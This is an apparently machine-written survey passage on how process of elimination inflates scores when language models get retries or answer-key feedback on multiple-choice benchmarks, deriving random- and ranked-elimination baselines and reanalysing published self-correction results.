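# Process of elimination in multi-attempt and feedback-driven evaluations of AI models

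## What a wrong answer reveals when the options are few

Process of elimination means reaching an answer by ruling out the alternatives. It complicates the testing of AI models whenever a model gets more than one attempt at a multiple-choice question. Researchers may give the model a second try after an error, show it a critique and ask for a revision, or collect twenty answers and count the best one. Scores often rise as a result. The model may have used the extra rounds to reason better, but each answer marked wrong also leaves fewer options, which makes the right one easier to guess.

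Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. It has learned that giant planets spin fast but doesn't know whether Jupiter or Saturn spins faster, and it picks Saturn. The evaluator's program marks the answer wrong, and the model then answers Jupiter, which is correct. This is recorded as a correction, although the model has worked out nothing new about how fast Jupiter turns and would have given the same second answer without any thinking in between. Even a model that knew nothing about planets would benefit from the feedback, because its chance of guessing correctly would rise from one in four on the first attempt to one in three on the second.

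Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it more information when there are fewer options. With k equally likely options, ruling one out provides log₂(k/(k−1)) of the log₂ k bits needed to identify the correct one. For a true/false item, this is the full one bit, so the model can infer the answer. For four options it is about 0.42 of 2 bits, and for ten options about 0.15 of 3.3. If a question instead asks for the length of Jupiter's day in minutes, with no options listed, "wrong" rules out only one number among hundreds and helps very little.

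A closed-answer task is a question whose answer must come from a short fixed list of options, such as A to D or true/false. An attempt is one complete answer that an evaluator could score. Exclusion means dropping an option because the model tried it and it was marked wrong, without rethinking the question. Oracle feedback is any feedback drawn from the answer key, from a detailed correction down to the single word "wrong". In the opposite condition, the model revises its answer with no outside information about whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) coined the name intrinsic self-correction for this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In the planet example, the model got both another chance to think and a shorter list at once. The shorter list is a confound, something that changes along with the thing under study and could produce the same result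 by itself.

Evaluations with several attempts differ mainly in who holds the answer key and how much of it gets through to the model.

| Loop | Who knows the right answer | What the model or judge learns | Can an option drop out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The evaluator's program, which checks each attempt | That the last answer was wrong | Yes, one option for every failed attempt |
| Critique and revise | The critic, if the critic has the key; otherwise only the evaluator | A written comment on the answer, sometimes with a hint | Yes, if the critic has the key or comments only on errors; otherwise the comment is just an opinion |
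| Self-refinement | Only the evaluator, who scores at the end | The model's own comments on its own answer | No, unless the key decides when the loop stops |
| Repeated sampling | Only the evaluator, who scores at the end | Nothing; every sample starts afresh | Not for the model, though scattered samples can cover a short list |
| Judged debate | The evaluator; the judge does not | Arguments for competing answers, usually two | Yes, if the judge finds one side's case false; with two answers that settles the matter |

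Repeated sampling can reward guessing when the options are few, even though no sample uses information from the others. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and with four options a handful of varied guesses will often include the right letter.

Feedback from the stopping rule is easier to overlook. In many experiments, the model is asked to review its answer and try again without being told that it was wrong, and the loop ends once the answer is right. Huang and colleagues reproduced this setup from earlier work on self-correction. They prompted the model to find problems with its previous answer and used the correct label to decide whether to run another round. Because the model receives this prompt only after an error, the prompt itself is oracle feedback.

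Suppose a model always switches to another option when asked to reconsider, without rethinking the question. If a program uses the answer key to send back only wrong answers, switching can't lower the model's accuracy, and each switch moves it away from an option known to be wrong. Without the key, the model also abandons every right answer that comes up for review. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a five-option benchmark of everyday knowledge, and found that its accuracy rose when they used the key but fell below its starting point when they kept the same prompts and removed the key.

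They also point out that the arrangement is an odd model of real use, since somebody who already has the answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask a language model for it. A loop that stops on success is a fair model of programming, however, because running the code against tests can show whether it works without anyone having the solution.

### Elimination as a way of solving a question

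Elimination can be legitimate reasoning, as when a doctor reaches a diagnosis by ruling out other diseases, or a student who cannot derive the answer shows that three of the options are false. What matters is the basis for ruling an option out. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to infer explanations, makes a useful distinction in its rubric for grading written reasoning. A passage counts as an elimination when it gives a specific reason against an alternative, such as a contradiction with an observed detail, but a flat statement that option B is incorrect does not count. Excluding an option after a failed attempt is like the flat statement, because the evaluation provides only a verdict, without a reason.

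Several research groups have tried to make models eliminate options on their own, without an answer key. *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) has a language model score every option, replaces those that score below average with a placeholder in the prompt, and then has the model choose among the rest. With FLAN-T5-XL, a model of 3 billion parameters, this beat ordinary multiple-choice prompting on five of eight tasks and roughly matched it on the other three. On eight further tasks, accuracy rose by 7 to 19 percentage points on four tests of logic and fell by 2 to 6 points on four tests of commonsense or social understanding. The samples for the first eight tasks were small, at 100 questions each. Exclusion cannot account for the gains, though, because the procedure doesn't use the correct answer.

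*It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) reduced the questions in four commonsense and science benchmarks to two options and asked models to pick either the correct one or the incorrect one. With two options, these tasks are logically equivalent. But GPT-3.5 and every size of the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon did worse at picking the incorrect option on all four benchmarks, and the smaller models often did worse than a coin flip. The gap was smaller for larger models. When asked the direct question again, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer at least 95% of the time, but its direct answers agreed with its eliminations only 72 to 87% of the time. Balepur and colleagues suspect this is because the training text probably contains many explanations of why right answers are right and few of why wrong ones are wrong.

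Those models are now outdated, but the weakness apparently persists in smaller newer ones. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between using a model's probabilities to eliminate options and asking it which options are wrong. When six models dropped the options to which they gave low probability, after a correction for bias toward certain answer letters, average accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9% on seven-option arithmetic and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam across many subjects. Prompting for the incorrect options instead lowered accuracy. On the arithmetic questions, Gemma-3-12B fell from 64.4% to 46.5% under the milder of two variants.

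A year later, in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) told two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to reject three of four options. They took the remaining option as the answer. When all four options were long, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by roughly 1 to 12 points. Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that rejection consistently degrades performance, but this slightly overstates their results. When the correct option was short and the wrong ones were long, one of the two models did better with rejection in three of four comparisons. Both models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

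Requiring the model to reject exactly three options is also harsh, because one mistake loses the whole question. A prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) lets the model strike as many options as it likes, with a point for each wrong option struck and zero for the question if it strikes the correct one. This rewards partial knowledge, but luck can still earn points. A guesser who strikes two of four options at random averages one point out of a possible three.

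In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that a model has to rule out every other option to be sure of the answer. On English questions from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%, while that of OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 89% to 65%. GPT-3.5's second score is far below what guessing would give, so an inability to eliminate options cannot fully explain it. According to the paper, test writers often use the phrase but seldom make it the right answer, and a model could easily have picked up a bias against it. Even so, the two models with the smallest relative losses on these questions, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, were both reasoning models.

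Reasoning models also use elimination without being told to. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports that on puzzles built from logical functions, models shift toward going through the trials one at a time and pruning the possibilities. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options of science questions but withheld the questions, then sorted 180 of the resulting chains of thought by strategy. One recurring strategy was discarding inaccurate options. In one case, the model dismissed a food chain because spiders eat insects and not grass, which is the kind of biology a school science test is meant to examine. It is less clear whether the strategy helps, because the chains that contained an elimination were not significantly more likely to end in a correct answer.

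Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models that can see the options while they reason tend to score much higher than they do on the same questions without options. Elimination is only one possible cause of that advantage, since a model can also plug each option into an equation and see which one fits.

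Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tried to measure the part that elimination plays. Their method, answer pooling, merges the options from several questions about the same text into one list. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, five questions with four options each share a list of twenty, and the model has to assign each question its answer. A model that recognizes the right answer should lose no accuracy, but one that chose it because the other three options looked worse may now pick an option written for another question. They call the lost accuracy the elimination credit. It was 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested, and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.47.

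The longer list could have lowered scores just by being longer, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated passages. Every text model then scored at least as well as it had under ordinary multiple choice. The loss must therefore come from plausible wrong options, not the format.

The term "elimination credit" still slightly overstates the effect, because a model that eliminates nothing and simply picks the best-looking option, with some error, will also err more often among twenty plausible candidates than among four. The pooled format even permits some elimination, since each option can be used only once and a model can rule out those it has already assigned to other questions. The models also answered with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so it remains unclear how much they would eliminate with more reasoning.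 The ordering of the models is harder to dispute. On a single attempt without feedback, a short list of options already helps weak models far more than strong ones, and any elimination that an answer key makes possible on later attempts adds to that help.

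## How much accuracy exclusion gives by itself

Some of the improvement from retries would appear even if the model never thought about the question again. The random-elimination baseline measures how much. It is the accuracy of a program that keeps the model's first answer if it is right and, after each error, guesses at random among the options not yet tried. Huang and colleagues published a version for questions with five options, but the general formula is easy to derive.

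### Guessing among the remaining options

Let M be the number of options, x the accuracy of the first attempt and r the number of retries. If the first answer is wrong, the right one is among the M − 1 options left. Guessing without repeats amounts to trying these options in a shuffled order, and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere in that order. It therefore comes up within r retries with probability r/(M − 1). This applies only to the questions that the model got wrong, a share of 1 − x, so the expected accuracy is

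x + (1 − x) × r/(M − 1)

for up to M − 1 retries. Counting step by step gives the same result. With four options, the first retry succeeds one time in three. The other two-thirds of the errors go to a second retry, which succeeds half the time and so recovers another third.

For a model that gets 60% right on its first attempt, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Options | One retry | Two retries | Three retries | Retries needed for 100% |
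|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 4 |
| 10 | 64.4% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 9 |

With two options, a single retry raises accuracy to 100% from any starting point, because only the right answer is left. A perfect score on a true/false test after one retry therefore shows only that the model switches its answer when told to. With ten options, three retries of guessing among the remaining options correct a third of the initial errors on average, the same share as one retry with four options.

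The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a later attempt gets right. Under random elimination it is r/(M − 1), whatever the model's starting accuracy, but the gain in points depends on that accuracy. With four options, one blind retry adds 16.7 points to a model at 50% and only 3.3 points to a model at 90%. Comparing recovery rates avoids the mistake of concluding from the larger gain that the weaker model uses feedback better, when both models have followed the same procedure.

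The formula also assumes that every question has the same number of options. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have ten, and a model gets 80% of the two-option questions and 40% of the ten-option questions right. Using the averages of six options and 60% accuracy, the formula predicts 68% after one retry. The correct figure is 73.3%, because the model reaches 100% on the two-option half and 46.7% on the ten-option half. When the number of options varies, evaluators should calculate the baseline question by question.

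### Moving to the second choice

A model rarely assigns equal probabilities to the remaining options. Suppose it gives each option j a probability p_j, exactly one option is right, and the evaluator marks the model's answer, option i, wrong. The probability of option i drops to zero, and the other probabilities, which add up to 1 − p_i, must now add up to 1, so each becomes p_j/(1 − p_i). This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, applied to the fact that option i is wrong. The order of the remaining options stays the same, so a model that does no further thinking moves to its original second choice, which is called ranked elimination.

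Suppose a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. If its beliefs are calibrated, then over many questions with these probabilities, its first choice is right 40% of the time, its second choice 35% of the time, and so on. One attempt then scores 0.40. With random elimination, one retry adds a third of the remaining 0.60, or 0.20, which raises accuracy to 0.60. With ranked elimination, the second choice now has a probability of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, so the retry adds 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.35 and raises accuracy to 0.75, a gain of 35 points without any new reasoning.

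The division and the multiplication cancel out, so the accuracy of ranked elimination after r retries is the sum of the r + 1 highest probabilities, or how often the right answer is among the model's top r + 1 choices. An evaluator can measure this from the first attempt alone. If the beliefs are calibrated, ranked elimination never does worse than random elimination, because the most likely remaining option is at least as likely as the average remaining one.

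Being told that an answer is wrong gives a model −log₂(1 − p_i) bits of information, where p_i is the probability it gave to that answer. For equally likely options, this matches the earlier figures of 1 bit with two options and about 0.42 bits with four. It gives 0.74 bits in the example, and 4.3 bits for a model that gave its wrong answer a probability of 95%. The feedback multiplies the probability of every remaining option, including the right one, by 1/(1 − p_i), which grows with p_i. The model may still end up less certain than before, because the remaining options may be about equally likely.

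*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) gives a rough idea of how uneven the remaining probabilities are in practice. For three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Song and Park removed each model's top choice, renormalised the other three probabilities as above, and computed the entropy of the result. They scaled the entropy so that 1 means three equally likely options and 0 means that one option has all the probability. The averages on four benchmarks ranged from 0.49 to 0.57. The example above has an entropy of 0.87, so it is much closer to blind guessing than the typical benchmark question was for these models. An entropy of 0.54, about the average on MMLU, results when one remaining option has 82% of the probability and the other two have 9% each.

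A second attempt would not necessarily be right 82% of the time, because the averages include questions that the models had already answered correctly, where the leading alternative is bound to be wrong, and because the probabilities may be overconfident. But the averages do suggest that these models usually have a clear second choice, and that they would not pick evenly among the remaining options.

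A second attempt helps only if the model changes its answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) showed models a question they had answered earlier, told them their answer had been wrong, and asked them to choose again without reminding them what they had chosen. Some recent models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again, but the effect was modest.

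### Dividing a gain into three parts

Random and ranked elimination together allow a gain to be divided into three parts:

- **Blind exclusion** is the gain from random elimination, (1 − x) × r/(M − 1).
- **Knowledge in the first ranking** is the further gain from trying the remaining options in the model's original order.
- **New reasoning** is the candidate explanation for whatever is left.

If the model in the example scored 0.80 after one retry, blind exclusion would account for 20 percentage points of the gain, the model's first ranking of the options for 15, and new reasoning for at most 5, barring other causes. In the planet example, the model that switched its answer from Saturn to Jupiter relied on its first ranking, since it already knew that giant planets spin fast.

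An older experiment on people shows how to separate the first two parts. Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, asked five volunteers to detect a faint vibration on a fingertip. Each trial had three intervals, only one of which contained the vibration, and the volunteers named the most likely interval and the second most likely. They gave both answers in the same trial, without learning in between whether the first was right, so a better second answer could not come from reconsidering after feedback.

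The volunteers' first choice was right in 77.7% of 1,000 trials. In the 223 trials where it was wrong, their second choice was right 150 times, or 67%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two remaining intervals. Counting the second choice as a retry would have raised accuracy by 15 points to 92.7%. Guessing at random after ruling out the first choice accounts for about 11 of these points, and the volunteers' initial ranking for about 4. In another experiment with weaker vibrations, the second choice was right after 57.5% of errors, which is closer to chance, as expected if the volunteers had less information.

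Evaluators could do the same with a language model by asking for its first and second choices together before giving any feedback. Reading the ranking from the model's probabilities takes less work but doesn't always succeed. Ackerman observes that models in thinking mode tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer by the time they give it, so the probabilities reveal little about how the other answers rank.

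It is important to record a model's second choice before the retry. *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead obtained it by replacing the model's first answer with "none of the options" and asking the question again. If the model picked another option, it then had to choose between its two picks. The right answer was among the two picks significantly more often than when the researchers paired the first pick with a random alternative. This confirms that a model's second choice is more likely to be right than a blind guess. But the model reasoned afresh to find its second pick, so the comparison mixes the model's initial knowledge with what it worked out later.

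Asking again can also change the ranking for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Renormalisation keeps the ratio between any two remaining options fixed. A chooser whose probabilities always behave this way when the list changes satisfies Luce's choice axiom. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They added one option to a choice between the right label for a text and its strongest rival. On close cases, the odds between the original two typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even though some of the added options received almost no probability.

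A small language model that read all the options in its prompt was much less stable, shifting by a factor of two to three. A system that scored each option separately hardly shifted. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an option is removed. A model asked how important family is might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". If the unpopular option "not at all important" were removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, and the ratio between them would fall from 12 to 5.

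Both studies changed the list of options. After a failed attempt, the rejected option usually stays in the list, so the size of the effect may not carry over to retries. Still, a model that switches from one remaining option to another may have switched because the prompt changed, not because it found a better argument.

A model that answers a question correctly may still get it wrong when the options change. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, gave models 26 variants of each five-option medical question, with the options reordered, removed or replaced but the right answer always present. GPT-4o got at least one variant wrong for about 14% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some wrong first answers are presumably just as unstable, and a model could correct those simply by answering again, an effect that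 repeated sampling relies on. The improvement that remains after accounting for exclusion therefore includes some of this luck as well as any new reasoning.

### What the baseline cannot show

The random-elimination baseline measures the accuracy that exclusion could produce, but a model may have reached its retry answers another way. Suppose a model makes 90 errors on four-option questions and gets one retry. Random elimination would recover 30. The model finds a real mistake in its reasoning on 20 questions, corrects those answers, and repeats its rejected answer on the other 70. Its recovery rate is 22%, below the baseline of 33%, yet all 20 corrections came from better reasoning. Another model might recover 50 of the 90 by moving to its second choice each time, and so beat the baseline without reconsidering any question.

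In one part of *Check The Scoreboard*, 31 models answered MMLU questions until they were correct, with a list of their rejected answers in the prompt. With four options, a model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 2/3 for a correct second, 1/3 for a correct third and nothing for the last. A model that guessed randomly among the remaining options after an error would average 1/3 of a point on those questions, so its total score would be x + (1 − x)/3, where x is its first-answer accuracy. Of the 31 models, 14 did better than this and 17 did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 0.930 where the formula predicts 0.908, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.905 against a prediction of 0.931. GPT-5 Mini, one of the models least willing to change a rejected answer, scored 0.926, slightly below its predicted 0.933.

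These comparisons are rough, because x comes from a separate run with a different prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.867 on a single attempt but only 0.830 when it could answer until correct. Every correct first answer earns a full point, so its first attempts must have been less accurate in the answer-until-correct run. Llama 3.1 405B's single-attempt accuracy was 0.689 with one prompt and 0.794 with a paraphrase of the same instructions. These figures give baselines of 0.793 and 0.863, so its actual score of 0.826 is above the baseline for the first prompt and below it for the second. Evaluators who use the baseline should take x from the first attempts of the same run.

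**Unequal difficulty.** If all questions have the same number of options, differences in difficulty do not affect random elimination, because the formula depends only on average accuracy. They do affect ranked elimination. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, so it gets 62.5% right at first. All its errors are on questions where it has no preference among the remaining options, so one retry brings it to 75%, the same as the random-elimination baseline. Now suppose another model is calibrated and, on every question, assigns 62.5% probability to its first choice and 25% to its second. It has the same first-attempt accuracy and baseline, but ranked elimination brings it to 87.5%. The 12.5-point difference comes from how the two models' knowledge is spread over the questions.

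A misconception can also make two wrong options look better than the right one. The model's second choice will then usually be wrong too, and ranked elimination can do worse than random guessing. The model's beliefs are not calibrated on such questions, and it might need new reasoning just to match random elimination. A result at that baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model only guessed.

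**Implausible distractors.** M includes every distractor (wrong option) on a multiple-choice question, even one nobody would choose. A four-option question with two absurd distractors is in effect a two-option question. A model that cannot decide between the two plausible answers will get it right half the time at first and always after one retry. Suppose half the questions on a test are like this, all four options are plausible on the other half, and the model guesses among the plausible options. Its accuracy starts at 37.5% and reaches 75% after one retry, while the formula with M = 4 predicts 58.3%. The model exceeds the prediction by almost 17 points only because it could recognise absurd answers from the start.

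Song and Park tested an extreme case by replacing the distractors in their benchmarks with city names. Average accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%, although each question still had four options. They also cite a rule of thumb from educational testing that a working distractor should attract at least about 5% of test takers, except on very easy questions. An evaluator could use such a threshold to count the plausible options, then use that count in place of M in the formula. The evaluator would have to count separately for each model, because in Song and Park's data, how evenly one model spread its remaining probabilities on a question had almost no correlation with how evenly another model did.

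Lengthening the list does not fully solve the problem, because the added wrong options may be easy to rule out. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) measured how the accuracy of Laya, a small model that classifies texts, falls as the list of options grows. If every wrong option competed equally, going from one wrong option to nine would divide the odds of a correct answer by nine. On the paper's fitted curves, the odds are divided by only 4.5 to 6.9. The texts were synthetic and all the models belonged to one family, so these figures should not be applied directly to language models in general.

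Results on MMLU-Pro support the same conclusion. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of three of its ten-option questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.43 to 0.25, while that of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by only 0.01. The weaker model had apparently gained accuracy by rejecting distractors without recognising the right answer. It would gain again on a retry, because a guess among the few options it still finds plausible succeeds more often than the one time in nine that the formula assumes.

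## Retries guided by the answer key

In March 2023, two papers reported that language models reasoned better when they criticised their own answers and tried again. In both, whether the model got another try depended on the answer key. Huang and colleagues replied that October in a paper whose first version compared the gains with random guessing.

### Self-correction that stops on the right answer

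In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement, a method in which the model answers a question, is prompted to find problems with its answer, and then uses that criticism to improve it. On reasoning benchmarks, they allowed at most two such rounds and stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. They described the correct label as another source of feedback. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, three of which consist of closed-answer tasks.

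| Benchmark | Options | First answer | After up to two revisions | Random elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 64.6% | 68.1% | 82.3% |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 5 | 60.2% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 2 | 48.8% | 61.8% | 100% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, comes from the formula for the random-elimination baseline, with two retries for the five-option benchmarks and one for StrategyQA. All three results fall far short of this baseline. On StrategyQA, switching the answer in the first round would have corrected every error, but GPT-3.5 corrected only a quarter of its errors in two rounds.

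These gains should not be attributed to exclusion. The same procedure corrected 34% of GPT-3.5's errors on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options, compared with 10% on CommonSenseQA and 18% on AQuA. If exclusion had been the main cause, the correction rate should have been higher on CommonSenseQA and AQuA, which have short lists of options.

The key also helped by preventing revisions to right answers. When Kim and colleagues removed the key, accuracy fell to 46.1% on CommonSenseQA and 72.8% on GSM8K, both below the first-answer scores.

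The other paper, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), tested an agent that writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. The test used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require the agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles and write a short answer. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the expected one and returned only success or failure. The agent could retry until it had failed a question three times in a row. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when the prompt included the relevant passages, and from 39% to 51% when the agent had to search for them.

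The agent received oracle feedback, because every verdict came from the answer key. Shinn and colleagues write that it corrected its mistakes without access to the true answer, which is accurate only in the sense that it never saw the answer's text. Process of elimination can explain little of the gain, because rejecting one written answer leaves countless others. Some evidence also suggests that the reflections helped. Adding them to a record of the last attempt improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over the record alone, and agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had failed at first.

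### The first comparison with guessing

Huang and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 all 1,221 questions in the standard CommonSenseQA development set and GPT-4 a random sample of 200, and allowed at most two rounds of self-correction.

Huang and colleagues found that retries guided by the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 85.5%. These gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, because by the paper's own figures, random guessing among the remaining options would have reached 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4.

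Their printed formula, x + (1 − x)/(5 − k), contains a small error: its round numbers are off by one from the results in their table, which fit a divisor of 4 on the first retry and 3 on the second. For GPT-3.5, the first retry adds a quarter of the missing 24.2 points, which gives 81.9%, and the second adds a third of the remainder, which gives 87.9%. The later version of the paper keeps the models' scores but omits the comparison with guessing.

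The published accuracies imply that GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% of its errors on retry and GPT-4 about 19%. On a five-option question, guessing at random among the remaining options would correct half of the errors on average after two retries.

GPT-3.5 beat guessing by about 22 questions, which is probably too many to be luck, but it could have done so without any new reasoning. Ranked elimination would produce the same result if, after a wrong first answer, the right one was the model's second or third choice 57% of the time. A model with no preference among the four remaining options would reach 50%, and one with any relevant knowledge could reach 57%.

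GPT-4 made 36 errors in its smaller sample and corrected 7 of them. A random guesser would correct 18 on average, and would correct 7 or fewer only about once in 6,000 runs. GPT-4 probably did worse mainly because it often kept its first answer.

It may even have been sensible for GPT-4 to keep its answer. The prompt asked it to look for problems but didn't explain that the program sent back only wrong answers, so it could be read as a routine request to double-check. GPT-3.5 switched answers more readily, which couldn't hurt its score as long as the answer key kept its right answers out of review.

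With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 8.4 points, from 75.9% to 84.3%. This gain is smaller than the 13.9 points on CommonSenseQA, but it is better evidence of something other than elimination, because the model corrected 35% of its maths errors and random elimination would have corrected almost none. Some of those corrections may still be luck, because Huang and colleagues sampled the model's answers with some randomness, and a second attempt can avoid a mistake made in the first without any useful criticism.

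In their response to Kim and colleagues, Huang and colleagues say the earlier paper reported a gain of around 15% on CommonSenseQA, but its table shows a gain of 3.6 points. The larger figure may come from a different version of that paper.

### Telling the model that it was wrong

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) told models explicitly that they had answered incorrectly, so the meaning of another prompt was not ambiguous. Their test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten exams in subjects such as law, medicine and maths. Nine models answered all the questions, and then eight kinds of agent built on each model retried the ones it had got wrong. The simplest agent, called Retry, was told only that its previous answer was wrong.

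Retry improved every model. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.7%, so it corrected 41 of its 214 errors, or 19%. Renze and Guven didn't compare this with guessing. One random choice among the untried options would correct 25% of errors on five-option questions and 33% on four-option questions.

| Model | First attempt | After Retry | Errors corrected | Recovery rate | Accuracy with random elimination |
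|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 64.1% | 74.5% | 104 of 359 | 29.0% | 73.1–76.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.7% | 72.4% | 107 of 383 | 27.9% | 71.3–74.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2% | 84.9% | 57 of 208 | 27.4% | 84.4–86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% | 81.3% | 62 of 249 | 24.9% | 81.3–83.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.6% | 68.6% | 90 of 404 | 22.3% | 69.7–73.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 82.7% | 41 of 214 | 19.2% | 84.0–85.7% |
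| Llama 2 70B | 37.6% | 48.1% | 105 of 624 | 16.8% | 53.2–58.4% |
| Mistral Large | 72.3% | 76.9% | 46 of 277 | 16.6% | 79.2–81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 37.2% | 75 of 703 | 10.7% | 47.3–53.1% |

The two accuracies in each row come from Renze and Guven, and the other figures are calculated from them. No model scored above the range. Three scored within it, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost exactly at the lower end, and the other five scored clearly below it. Failed requests to the models may have shifted a few scores, by up to 2.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral Large, but this is too little to change the overall pattern.

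Llama 2 70B gained more points than Claude 3 Opus only because it had three times as many errors to correct.

For GPT-4, the results by exam allow a more exact baseline. The maths exam AQuA-RAT and the three sections of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, offer five options, and the other six exams normally offer four. GPT-4 made 120 errors on the five-option exams and 94 on the others, so random elimination would correct about 30 and 31 respectively. The total of 61 is 20 more than GPT-4 corrected, and would have brought its accuracy to 84.7%.

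The average can obscure results on individual exams. Renze and Guven report that self-reflection helped most on the LSAT's analytical reasoning section, where test takers work out arrangements that satisfy a set of rules. With Retry, GPT-4 gained 12 points on this section, more than on any other exam. But it corrected only 12 of its 67 errors (18%), while guessing would have corrected about 17 of them.

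On the maths section of the SAT, a college admission test, GPT-4 gained only 9 points, but it had made just 10 errors and corrected 9 of them. A random guesser would do that well less than once in 2,000 tries. This was the most striking result from ten exams, which makes it less remarkable, and ten errors is a small sample. Still, eliminating wrong answers does not explain the result well. GPT-4 may have found its slips by working through the calculations again.

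Renze and Guven report that every improvement was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. Their test compares the number of wrong answers that became right with the number of right answers that became wrong. The second number was always zero because the agents never retried a question that the model had answered correctly. By their method, 13 corrected answers out of 1,000 questions are enough to reach that level of significance. A program guessing at random would have passed easily, so the test shows that something changed but not why.

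#### The missing first answer

The prompt for the second attempt said that the model's first answer was wrong, but didn't show which option it had chosen. This makes excluding that option harder than the baseline assumes. The model would have to work out what it had probably answered, for example by reaching the same option again and then inferring that it must be the rejected one.

Guessing among all the options, including the rejected one, may therefore be a fairer comparison. It would correct 20% of errors with five options and 25% with four. For GPT-4, that is about 47 errors, compared with the 41 the model corrected, so even this kind of guessing would have matched or slightly beaten the overall result.

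Renze and Guven suggest that Retry may help because the model is more diligent after learning that it failed, or because it reasons through the question again and chooses the second most likely answer. The second hypothesis is a form of ranked elimination. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because it didn't record a second choice before the feedback and had no group that answered again without being told of an error. The SAT maths result fits greater diligence better, but overall recovery rates were low, so there is little gain to explain under either hypothesis.

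#### Reflections written with the answer in view

Besides the verdict, the other agents received notes that the model wrote after seeing the question, its own failed solution and the correct answer. In these notes, the model explained its mistake, listed keywords for the type of error, solved the problem again, and gave instructions and general advice. A program removed the option letters and the text of the options from the notes for all but one of these agents.

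GPT-4's accuracy rose to 83.2% with the keywords, 84.0% with the advice, 84.9% with the instructions, 87.6% with the explanation and 92.5% with the worked solution. Renze and Guven acknowledge that explanations, instructions and solutions can reveal the right answer indirectly. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem may make the result easy to work out even after a program has deleted the final number.

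Among the shorter reflections, keywords and advice left GPT-4 slightly below the random-elimination baseline of 84.7%, and instructions brought it almost exactly to that level, even though the model could see the correct answer when it wrote them. GPT-4 did much better than guessing when given the explanation or the worked solution, but this may show only that it could follow hints from someone who knew the answer. Its score with the uncensored notes sets a limit on how well it could follow such hints, and even then it missed 29 of the 214 questions.

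#### A small test without the answer

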